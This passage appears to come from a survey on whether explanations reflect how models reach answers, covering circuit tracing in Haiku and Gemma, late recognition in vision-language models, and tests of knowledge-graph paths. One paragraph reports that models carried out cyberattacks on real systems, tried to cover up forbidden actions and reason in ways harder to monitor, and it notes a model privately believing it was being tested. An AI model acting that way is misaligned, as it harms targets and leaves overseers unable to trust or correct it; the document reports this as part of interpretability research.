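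They then tested the map by changing the activity inside Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They had fixed the groups and their labels before these tests, so they could not adjust the map to fit the results.

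In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". As in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment with invented facts, the new answer was predictable.

The swap resembles editing a triple. If someone changed the graph to put Dallas in California, the same query would return Sacramento. But Haiku also had a shortcut to the answer, which a graph query does not, and the swap does not measure how much that shortcut contributed to the original "Austin". The researchers also had to choose how strongly to activate the new features. Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the sentence.

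Some of the agreement between map and model is also automatic. In these tests, Lindsey and colleagues held activity at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer are guaranteed to match the map. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The same method can find steps that nobody would guess from the text. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

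### Building a circuit from a picture

Tracing is harder with pictures because the image input contains no words to label. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. The model's image encoder turns a picture into 256 embeddings, which a 34-layer language model processes together with the text. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. An MLP is hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

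The researchers therefore trained a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder. It receives the same input x and learns to produce the same output, but it has to do so through a small number of active features:

features = the 48 largest values of ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

output = W₂ × features + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The input has 2,560 numbers. At one of the sizes tested, a transcoder has 64 times as many features, or 163,840, at each layer. It can use only 48 at a time, which encourages each feature to specialise in one thing. Training took about 60 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, with 360,000 examples of plain text, captioned images, and questions about pictures.

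A transcoder only approximates the part it replaces. Yang and colleagues calculate what it misses:

error = MLP(x) − transcoder(x)

They include this difference in the circuit as an error node. Nobody can interpret an error node, but a large one is a warning that something unreadable contributed to the answer.

To connect the features, they run the model on one picture and one prompt, then freeze the attention patterns and other parts that do not respond proportionally to their input. What remains is multiplication and addition, so each link has a definite strength:

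A = a × w

Here a is the source feature's activation, and w is the local weight, which is how much the target changes for each unit of the source. As an invented example, suppose a feature for round objects has an activation of 4 and a local weight of 0.5 on a feature for planets, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. A feature for dusty surfaces contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node takes away 0.2. The planet feature receives 3.0 in total, two-thirds of it from the feature for round objects.

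Unlike KAT's weights, these strengths measure what each source contributed to its target, and they add up exactly to the target's input. But w is valid only for this picture and prompt, and only while the frozen parts stay frozen. Removing the roundness feature from a running model might also change the attention patterns, so the effect could differ from the calculated 2.0.

After the software discards the weakest links, a circuit usually has fewer than 2,000 features, which researchers interpret by hand. They look at the text and pictures that activate each feature most strongly, decide what these have in common, and group features that seem to have the same function. For features that respond to images, they also use heat maps of the regions the encoder attended to, though the maps sometimes miss the relevant part of the picture. Adding 30 photographs of sea otters made the features in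 a sea otter circuit much easier to label.

In one case, Gemma received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". The circuit began with general visual features for planets, continued through more specific ones, and reached a feature that responded to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. That feature contributed most to the answer "Mars". In general, features that combined words and appearance appeared only from about layer 20 onward.

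To test the circuit, Yang and colleagues traced a second one from a picture of Earth. They then returned to the Mars picture, suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and activated those for Earth. The later features and the final answer changed to Earth. This is the visual counterpart of swapping Texas for California, but the evidence is weaker because Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself, whereas the Mars experiment used a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs. The result shows that the circuit describes this modified version. The original Gemma may well respond in the same way, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

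The Mars circuit also contained active features for rockets and space shuttles, though the picture showed neither. Ahab's queries returned only the links that matched their pattern, but a neural network activates many associations, some of which may not affect the answer.

A picture of a six-fingered hand is a better example of what a circuit can reveal. Gemma answered that there were five fingers. The circuit led from the image embeddings to a feature that combined the look of a hand with the number five, and from there to the answer. The researchers found no active feature for six, although other pictures had activated features for groups of three objects. Gemma's answer apparently came from what hands usually look like and not from counting, much like PICa's guess that bedroom walls were white. If Gemma had explained its answer by writing "I can see five fingers", a reader would have looked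 for a counting error.

The circuit doesn't show why this happened. The image encoder may have failed to pass on information about the sixth finger, or the language model may not have used it. It's also possible that the model has a feature for six but the transcoders failed to learn it.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and did so much of the labelling by hand that they could not measure how often the circuits were right. They also report that their transcoders, which handle one layer each, produced many near-duplicate visual features. When they traced sums, they found it hard to distinguish the features that did the calculation from those that represented its result.

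### Recognising something too late

A handful of circuits can show that a network sometimes follows steps, but testing whether the order of those steps affects its answers requires a larger experiment. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran one on 14 vision-language models.

One example is a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier with a question about which country it is in. A model has to recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. In a graph system, these steps would be entity linking followed by a query for one triple.

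The researchers first asked each model to name what the picture showed and discarded the question if the model could not. They then compared its answers to questions using pictures with answers to questions that named the subject in text. Models such as LLaVA connect an image encoder to an existing language model with a small adapter, so for these the text answers came from the original language model. Models trained on images and text together from the start answered both versions. Each comparison used 1,000 questions.

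Eleven of the 14 models did worse from pictures, two did equally well, and one did better. The researchers also repeated the test with instructions to reason in writing before answering. These are eight of the models:

| Model | Text | Picture | Text, with written reasoning | Picture, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
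| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly from pictures, while its language model answered 30% correctly from text. LLaVA could name everything in those pictures, so a failure to recognise the subject doesn't explain the difference. Ma and colleagues found a different fault in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often had not identified the subject.

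Venhoff and colleagues' explanation depends on the order of the layers. A network runs through its layers once for each word it produces. When a question contains the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", early MLPs at the position of the name retrieve facts about it, and later layers move the relevant fact to the position where the answer begins. When the question comes with a picture, a LLaVA model's early layers receive image embeddings that don't closely resemble any word. The network identifies the glacier only in its middle or later layers, after the layers that are best at retrieving facts, so it can recognise the glacier too late to use a fact stored in its weights. A graph query avoids this problem because every triple about the glacier is available whenever the system reaches that node.

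To find out which layers mattered, the researchers added random noise to the name or the picture and estimated how much each part of the network would help restore the original answer. In the text models, early layers mattered at the position of the name and middle-to-late layers at the end of the question. In three LLaVA models, only the middle-to-late layers mattered. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy when given pictures, both sets of layers mattered.

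They also trained a simple classifier on the activity at each layer to predict which of 50 kinds of thing was in a picture. It did badly on the early layers of the LLaVA models and improved sharply from the middle onwards, but did well throughout Gemma and Qwen. A classifier can show that information is present at a layer, but not that the network uses it there, so these results needed a causal test.

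The researchers used activation patching. For each of the three LLaVA models, they took 100 questions that the text model had answered correctly and the vision-language model had not. They gave the text model the name, saved the output of its early MLPs, and inserted this output into the vision-language model as it processed the picture. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they inserted the same output at random positions.

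The test supports the explanation but leaves almost two-thirds of the errors uncorrected. Some of the shortfall may come from the method, since training on pictures had altered the language model inside each LLaVA and the saved activity no longer fitted it exactly. But the researchers chose each position by estimating where the insertion would most favour the text model's answer, which was correct on all these questions. Random patching did not use these estimates. They also reported the range of layers that worked best. The gap between 35% and 16% may therefore overstate how much the position itself matters.

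A third comparison fits the explanation less well. The researchers copied each LLaVA model's later activity back into earlier layers, which should give the model a second chance to retrieve the fact after a late recognition. This corrected only 13% of the answers. Early layers may be unable to use activity in the form that later layers produce, but the result leaves some doubt about whether timing is the whole problem.

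Written reasoning is another way to give a model a second chance. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is part of the text and passes through every layer from the first. In Venhoff and colleagues' test, the instructions told the model to describe the picture, identify the subject and summarise what it knew before answering. These instructions improved 13 of the 14 models' answers from pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, and the researchers say its responses often became less structured. Writing also added 1 to 7 points when the question named the subject in text, so late recognition cannot account for all the improvement. But 11 models gained more with pictures than with text, as expected if late recognition is part of the cause.

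The case for tracing is strongest here because the internal evidence suggests why LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse with pictures, while accuracy scores alone could show only that it did. The evidence also helps explain why some models avoid the problem. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also uses an adapter, but it was trained on far more images and text, over 4 trillion tokens, and it recognises things early. The finding describes a tendency across many questions, though, and doesn't explain any single answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that earlier work on where models recall and reason does not imply a strict division between layers.

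### How a circuit compares with a graph path

The most obvious difference is in what the nodes mean. In DBpedia, the node for giraffes stands for giraffes because the graph's builders defined it that way. A feature's label, by contrast, is a researcher's summary of what seems to activate the feature, and many features do not correspond to an entity. The sea otter circuit included a feature for sea lions, one for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs, and one for the Pacific coast from California to Japan. All three are relevant to a sea otter, but only the last resembles a fact that a graph might store.

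A feature's label can also be accurate and still mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes two features that were active when a model answered that grass is green. Both responded to text about the colour, and both made words for green more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the codes that web pages use for colours. When the question was "What is the hex value of green?", suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

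Anthropic's researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, on a scale where 0 means it always ranked the right feature first and guessing would average 0.5. Given the usual examples of what activates each feature, Claude scored 0.457. When it also had the words each feature promotes and the later features each one connects to, it scored 0.355. The researchers chose groups that were hard to tell apart and describe the work as preliminary, but the results suggest that someone who reads only the labels on a circuit can easily pick the wrong node as the cause.

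The links in a circuit also contain less information than the links in a knowledge graph. The triple (Dallas, located-in, Texas) includes the relation between the two places. A link in a circuit has only a strength and a sign, so it can show that activity for Dallas increased activity for Texas, but not that Dallas is in Texas. The reader supplies that relation from general knowledge.

A circuit describes what caused an answer and, in favourable cases, the steps that led to it, but it doesn't provide a source either, so anyone who wants to check the fact has to look it up elsewhere. If a model had learned that the capital of Texas was Houston, an accurate circuit would lead from Dallas to Texas to Houston, and nothing in it would mark the last step as wrong.

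Unlike a witness, a circuit also isn't guaranteed to be enough to produce the answer. Yang and colleagues added nodes until they accounted for 80% of the estimated influence on the output, and some of those nodes could be errors that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they believe that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their published examples are the successes, so a reader can't assume that a circuit for another question would be as clear as the one for Dallas.

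Tracing the path inside a model also takes more work than it did with Ahab, which could print its path as soon as it had an answer. For one simple question about a picture, Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a graphics processor to compute the links. Collecting examples for about 1,000 features took another 20 hours of processor time, and then people had to label and group the features. Lindsey and colleagues, with better tools and a text-only prompt, report that a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and see the overall picture within one to two hours, though tests take longer. At one hour each, the 2,000 questions in VISPATH-Bench would take one person about a working year. This much work per question may be acceptable for a developer investigating a serious failure, but not for a user who wants an explanation with every answer.

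### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact, as in the Dallas example. Over the previous year, it had focused more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to obtain.

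One reason to trace the path inside the model is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models had also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. These developments make internal evidence more valuable, but the tools for gathering it need to work quickly on many outputs, so a circuit that takes an afternoon to label is of little use.

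The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two language models. One describes a snapshot of activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. The two are trained together to bring the reconstruction closer to the original, so a description that leaves out most of the information scores badly. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although its output had not mentioned this.

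These descriptions are easier to read than a circuit, but they may again be plausible without being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they check their findings with other methods. A description also does not show the path to an answer. For the toy bear, it might mention a bear and winter, which would suggest that the network had recognised the toy, but not whether the answer "hibernate" depended on that. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they are not reliable enough to be its main line of defence.

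A simpler tool lists the concepts a model represents at each layer. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that discards noisy measurements and more reliably picks out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Ideally, the list for the Dallas sentence would include "Texas". To find out whether the answer depended on that concept, a researcher would still have to suppress it and run the model again.

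Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that its team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress. Neel Nanda co-wrote both that post and *Too Late to Recall*, which answers one question about timing with simpler measurements and without a full circuit.

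Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that networks are not too tangled to read directly. The paper claims that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one family of image models, ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata thinks most neurons in much larger models are also easy to interpret, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could build circuits from a network's own neurons, without transcoders or the errors they introduce, but would still have to test which neurons affected the answer.

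## Does the displayed graph path produce the answer?

Researchers have to change the activity inside a network to test a circuit. They can test a path through a knowledge graph more easily, by editing the graph and asking the question again. When a query supplies the answer, the new answer is certain to follow from the edited facts.

It is less certain that the displayed path produced the answer when a neural network learns to find paths or to combine graph facts with text, or when a language model reads graph facts and then writes the answer. Researchers have presented graph paths as explanations in all these cases, often without checking whether the paths made sense or affected the answer.

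### Do the paths make sense?

MINERVA, a program from 2018, learned by trial and error to walk through a graph. Given the incomplete triple (Bob Seger, instrument, ?), a program of this kind starts at Bob Seger, follows links, and answers with the entity where it stops. This lets it propose facts missing from the graph, for example that Seger plays the piano. The path serves as the reason for adding the new triple.

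Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, had people judge such reasons. In one example, a program correctly answered that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but its path went through places of birth and death. Many people in the graph were born and died in Los Angeles, and most deaths are natural, so this path often leads to the right answer. It gives no reason to think that any particular person died naturally.

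To measure how common this was, the researchers took 176,524 triples from Wikidata and set aside 5% for testing. They found about 16 million paths of up to three links that could connect the two ends of a test triple. That was too many to rate, so they grouped paths with the same sequence of relations into one rule, which left 96,019 rules. Ten people rated each sampled path as reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and a rule's score was the average for its sampled paths. The raters covered all of the 15,458 most promising rules, and the researchers estimated scores for the rest from small samples.

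In one path, Sheryl Crow plays the guitar because she is a guitarist and guitarists use guitars. This path scored 1. In another, which scored 0, Rani Mukherjee appeared in the film *Veer-Zaara* because she is married to its producer.

Lv and colleagues then calculated three figures for each program:

path recall = share of test triples for which it finds any path to the right answer

local interpretability = average score of its preferred path in those cases

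global interpretability = path recall × local interpretability

MINERVA found a path for 70.7% of the test triples, and those paths scored 28.1% on average. The researchers report the product of these two figures as 19.8%, presumably calculated from unrounded values, since 0.707 × 0.281 gives 19.9%. The product matters because a program can get a high average score by offering very few paths, as NeuralLP did.

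| System | Path recall | Local interpretability | Global interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLP | 10.2% | 80.4% | 8.2% |
| MINERVA | 70.7% | 28.1% | 19.8% |
| RuleGuider, best version | 89.3% | 34.3% | 30.6% |
| AnyBURL | 98.9% | 38.4% | 38.0% |
| Best-rated path available | 99.9% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

On this test, AnyBURL gave better reasons than RuleGuider, the best of the programs that trained a neural network to walk the graph. AnyBURL instead searches the graph for readable rules, such as the one about occupations and instruments, and gives each a confidence score based on how often it holds. It also ranked the right answer first for 45.9% of the test triples, while none of those programs exceeded 41.8%.

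The last row shows what a program would score if it always chose the path that people rated highest. It would still miss more than a third of the possible points, because the graph often contains no good reason for a fact. A person's cause of death, for example, rarely follows from the other things a graph records about them.

Rating rules instead of individual paths could have distorted these results, so the researchers also had people rate 300 paths from each program directly. The two sets of scores differed by 1.8 points on average. MINERVA's score rose to 25.3%, still below RuleGuider's 30.1% and AnyBURL's 35.9%.

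All these ratings measure plausibility, as did the examiners' marks for Ahab's reasons. The route through Los Angeles is a bad argument for "natural causes", but the program did follow it to reach that answer, so the displayed path is a faithful record. The path is useful because a person who reads it will know not to trust the answer, but it doesn't show why the network selected that route over another.

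### Damaging the graph

In other systems, the answer is not the end of a path at all. MHGRN answers multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One part of it converts the question and a possible answer into an embedding. Another does the same for the surrounding triples in ConceptNet. A final part scores the combination, and the system picks the answer with the highest score:

score = classifier(text embedding, graph embedding)

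MHGRN also gives each path a weight, and researchers have used the path with the largest weight as an explanation. But the text embedding alone might be enough to determine the answer.

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this by training MHGRN on the correct graph, freezing the model, and then damaging the whole graph. They swapped relations between triples, replaced relations with unlikely ones, redirected links to unrelated entities, or deleted all but ten links. They also trained a separate program to replace relations so that the graph's meaning changed as much as possible while MHGRN's accuracy stayed high. For example, it changed (print, antonym, handwritten) to (print, not-desires, handwritten).

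| Graph available during the test | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| Original graph | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Relations swapped | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Relations replaced | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| Links redirected | 67.0% | 52.2% |
| All but ten links deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Learned corruption | 67.7% | 55.5% |
| Graph embedding set to zero | 66.4% | 54.0% |

On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, deleting almost every link lowered MHGRN's accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the links contributed very little, though the entities were still there and may have helped. When zeros replaced the graph embedding (last row), MHGRN still beat the version without a graph by 4.4 points, down from 6. Most of its advantage therefore cannot have come from facts the graph supplied during the test, and may have come from differences in training.

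CommonsenseQA gave a different result. Its authors built the questions from ConceptNet, so the graph is more likely to contain what they ask about. Every simple kind of damage wiped out the graph's benefit. The learned corruption preserved more than half of it:

(55.5 − 53.4) / (57.2 − 53.4) = 0.55

So MHGRN did use the graph on CommonsenseQA, but it could get much of the benefit from triples that make little sense to a person. The program that made the learned corruption was rewarded partly for keeping accuracy high, so its success doesn't mean that MHGRN would stay accurate with ordinary errors in the graph. Together, the two tests support the conclusion that a graph can improve a network's accuracy without the network using the facts in the way a displayed path suggests. They don't show whether a particular path affected a particular answer. Individual answers could change without changing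 the average accuracy, if as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Raman and colleagues found a similar pattern in RippleNet, which recommends films. It scored 97.46 out of 100 with the original graph and 97.45 after they replaced the relations. Deleting nearly all the links reduced its score to 90.22, slightly below the 91.30 it achieved without a graph. RippleNet evidently needed the connections between films, but the names of the relations, which a user would read as the reason for a recommendation, made almost no difference to its score.

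The researchers also asked three people to rate MHGRN's preferred paths for 30 questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored about 0.36 for readability on both sets of questions. For relevance to the question and answer, they scored only 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. After the learned corruption, the relevance scores were 0.12 and 0.10. The sample was small and the raters agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, so the differences between the two graphs mean little. But even the original graph's paths were hardly persuasive, although MHGRN had answered the questions correctly.

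### Answers from the graph or from the model's memory

MHGRN used a small text model from 2018. In newer systems such as Think-on-Graph, a large language model searches the graph and then writes the answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines where these systems depart from the graph.

One example question is "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" A system has to find the directors and then keep only the Americans. In the example, 97 actors have won the award. A system that keeps three entities at each step drops 94 of them, along with any director who worked only with those 94. It may also have to judge entities that have no readable name, since an actor like Adrien Brody may appear only as the code "m.0f4vbz".

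The model may then decide from memory which directors are American. In the example, it wrongly includes Tom Hooper, who is British. A path linking Hooper to an Oscar winner could be correct and still leave out the step that went wrong, because the system never looked up Hooper's nationality.

Liu and colleagues' own system, CCoR, has the language model choose relations and leaves the entities as gaps. For this question, it builds a query along these lines:

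(Best Actor Oscar, winner, ?actor)

(?actor, worked-with, ?director)

(?director, nationality, America)

The database drops none of the 97 actors and checks each director's nationality. Its output is the answer, as in *MARS*, so the stored facts determine the answer. CCoR can't always complete these steps. If it finds the directors but cannot check their nationality, the language model filters the list from memory. If it cannot find the directors, the model answers the whole question from memory.

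The researchers measure how often each of these things happens with the Knowledge-Grounded Rate. An answer earns 1 point if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies candidates and the model makes the final choice, and 0 if it comes from the model alone. The rate is the average. If a system gave six answers of the first kind, two of the second and two of the third, its rate would be:

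(6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 70%

They compared several systems, all using the language model GPT-4.1-mini. The answer score is F1, applied here to the list of answers.

| System | WebQSP, answer score | WebQSP, grounded rate | CWQ, answer score | CWQ, grounded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning without a graph | 46.4 | 0% | 35.2 | 0% |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5% | 41.2 | 30.3% |
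| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3% | 42.2 | 37.1% |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4% | 57.8 | 69.1% |

More of the questions in CWQ include conditions like "American". Think-on-Graph's rate there is 30.3%. Since a mixed answer earns half a point, at most 60.6% of its answers drew on the graph at all, and at least 39.4% came from the model alone.

Removing CCoR's method for checking conditions lowered its rate on CWQ from 69.1% to 49.8%, and the share of questions it answered correctly from 67.0% to 60.3%. On 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, CCoR's rate was 61.9% with GPT-4.1-mini and 77.3% with the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

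One CWQ question asks which team Nate Robinson played for that has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph made 32 and 30 calls to the language model, failed to find the team in the graph, and answered "University of Washington" from memory. CCoR found eight teams linked to Robinson and used the fight song to select the expected answer, Washington Huskies football. "University of Washington" is close enough to the expected answer that a reader might accept it and assume it came from the graph.

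The Knowledge-Grounded Rate records which stage supplied each answer. For CCoR, this record comes from the software's log, so it is more dependable than the labels that KG-TRACES's model writes on its own steps. But the rate is not a perturbation test, so an answer that a language model picks from a list of graph entities earns half a point whether or not the model would have given the same answer without the list. A system can also earn a full point when it runs the wrong query. And because Liu and colleagues designed both the measure and CCoR, full marks go to the kind of answer that CCoR is designed to produce.

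They also multiply the rate by the answer score, which gives 39.9 for CCoR on CWQ. This figure combines separate averages for correctness and grounding, so it doesn't show whether the correct answers were the ones that came from the graph.

### Removing facts to see what mattered

When a language model writes the final answer, researchers can remove parts of the graph evidence and see whether the answer changes. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) did this with medical questions. A language model first built a graph from medical articles. For each question, the system found the shortest path between the entities mentioned, turned the path into a paragraph, and gave the paragraph to a model to help it answer.

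One question describes a baby born without kidneys. This left too little fluid in the womb, a condition called oligohydramnios, so the lungs did not develop fully. The options for classifying the case were an association, a dysplasia, a sequence and a syndrome. Doctors call it a sequence, because one defect leads to the next. The system retrieved this path:

underdeveloped lungs → is risk factor for → persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn → has risk factor → oligohydramnios

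With the full path, the model answered "an association". It answered "a sequence" when the researchers removed either the middle entity or only the relation "has risk factor". But when they removed the whole second triple, which includes that relation, it answered "an association" again.

The system then showed the user a message that persistent pulmonary hypertension was "the most important condition for answering the question". It did have the largest effect in this test, but the model gave the wrong answer with it and the right answer without it. A user who took the message as support for "an association" would therefore have misunderstood it. The removals also left broken phrases such as "is risk factor for – has risk factor", and the odd wording alone might have changed the answer. Ruling that out would require equally awkward edits that kept the facts intact.

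Balanos and colleagues also compared the effects of removing whole triples, single entities and relations. Removing a whole triple had the greatest effect in 57 of 128 examples from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 41 for entities and 30 for relations. On the general test MMLU, whole triples had the greatest effect in 23 of 37 examples. This is unsurprising, since removing a triple takes out the most information. The counts don't show how often a removal changed the answer. The method made about 20 calls to the language model per question, while RAG-Ex, which removes words from the retrieved text, made more than 60.

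Removing one fact at a time would make both of BayTours's boat tours look irrelevant, since either is enough to keep the travel agency in the results. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, describe a method that can avoid this by removing random groups of triples. It generates an answer from each of 20 damaged graphs and compares these answers with the original. It then fits an equation that, in simplified form, is:

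similarity to original answer = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if a triple is present and 0 if it is missing, and each b estimates how much that triple matters. For BayTours, we can count the similarity as 1 if the agency appears in the results and 0 if it doesn't. Fitting the equation to all four combinations of the two tours gives each tour a value of 0.5. This is better than zero, but the equation still can't represent the fact that one tour is enough, so it predicts 0.75 when one remains instead of the true value of 1.

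The researchers tested KG-SMILE on ten questions about a diabetes graph. They marked which parts of the graph were relevant to each question and measured how well KG-SMILE's estimates identified those parts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. The average score was 0.878 when the language model always output the most likely next word, and 0.744 when its output was more random. In the first setting, six questions scored 1 and two scored 0.5, including one about which lifestyle changes best prevent a form of diabetes in newborns.

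The researchers marked what the model should have used, so an accurate explanation would score badly if the model used something else. The drop from 0.878 to 0.744 could mean that the explanations got worse, that the model relied less on the relevant facts, or both. The researchers also report that their equations fitted the answers almost perfectly. That would happen automatically if an equation had at least as many adjustable numbers as there were damaged graphs, so it is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

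Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, criticise KGRAG-Ex for having no proper test of its explanations, and try to provide one for their own system. XGRAG builds a graph from a story, and merges nodes that refer to the same thing, such as "Dr. Watson" and "Watson". It then removes one node or link at a time and measures the change in the answer:

importance = 1 − similarity between the original and new answers

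The researchers used an F1 score to compare the parts of the graph that XGRAG identified as important with a reference list. XGRAG scored 0.62 when it removed nodes and 0.52 when it removed links, while RAG-Ex scored 0.54 when it removed words. XGRAG's advantage therefore depended on which part of the graph it removed.

The main problem is the reference list. Li and colleagues counted a node or link as relevant if its wording was similar to the model's answer. This works for one of their examples, in which two characters set off to wash clothes and the graph contains a node called "Clothes". It would work badly for the question about the country with the Northern District, because the triple linking the Northern District to Israel is essential to the answer "Parliamentary system" but shares little wording with it. If a model gave a wrong answer from memory, the list would consist of whatever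 in the graph resembled that answer. The score therefore measures whether the explanation looks relevant, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may introduce bias.

XGRAG also divides every importance score by the largest one for the same question. Suppose removing three nodes, one at a time, changed the answer by 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The adjusted scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0, so the first node would appear highly influential even though removing it barely changed the answer. XGRAG could therefore list "important" facts for a model that almost completely ignored the graph. Printing the original scores alongside the adjusted ones would show readers how small the effects were.

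The tests used small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and several of the comparisons used only "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". On that story, XGRAG's F1 ranged from 0.44 to 0.71 depending on the model. When duplicate nodes were not merged, the highest-scoring model's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.41. The story was also very likely in the models' training data, so they could have answered some questions without the graph.

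### Putting false facts in the graph

Removing a fact from the graph is a weak test when the model can supply it from memory. Inserting a false fact can show whether an answer came from the graph or from memory, because the two then give different answers. Suppose a researcher changed Israel's form of government in the graph to "absolute monarchy" and asked again about the country with the Northern District. A system that queries the graph would return "absolute monarchy". If a language model still answered "parliamentary system", the displayed path could not be the source of its answer.

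*Breaking the Chain* (2026) gives a way of scoring such tests, though it doesn't use knowledge graphs. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false criteria and then giving a total. The researchers first check whether the total matches the list. They then flip some of the entries and check whether the model's total changes to match. If a model passes only the first check, its list agrees with its total but didn't determine it. A graph path can likewise agree with an answer without having determined it.

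*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to the experiment with Israel. Its simplest tests change one link in a small graph and ask questions that need two links. Suppose a model is given the false statement that Paris is in Italy and asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. To answer "Italy", it has to remember that the tower is in Paris and take the location of Paris from the statement. The study found that models often ignored the new information and answered from memory. In other cases, they relied on it too heavily and failed to use what they already knew. Both problems persisted with different prompts and after further training. Even with a graph this simple, a displayed path containing the false link would therefore be an unreliable guide to how the model had answered.

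Larger tests show that errors in a graph can change many answers. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) made small changes to the documents from which two systems build their graphs. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% in Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% in LightRAG, the system that XGRAG uses. These systems depended on the material they retrieved, but the changes affected both the documents and the graphs. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show that the new answers followed from the altered facts, whereas the predicted answers in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment did.

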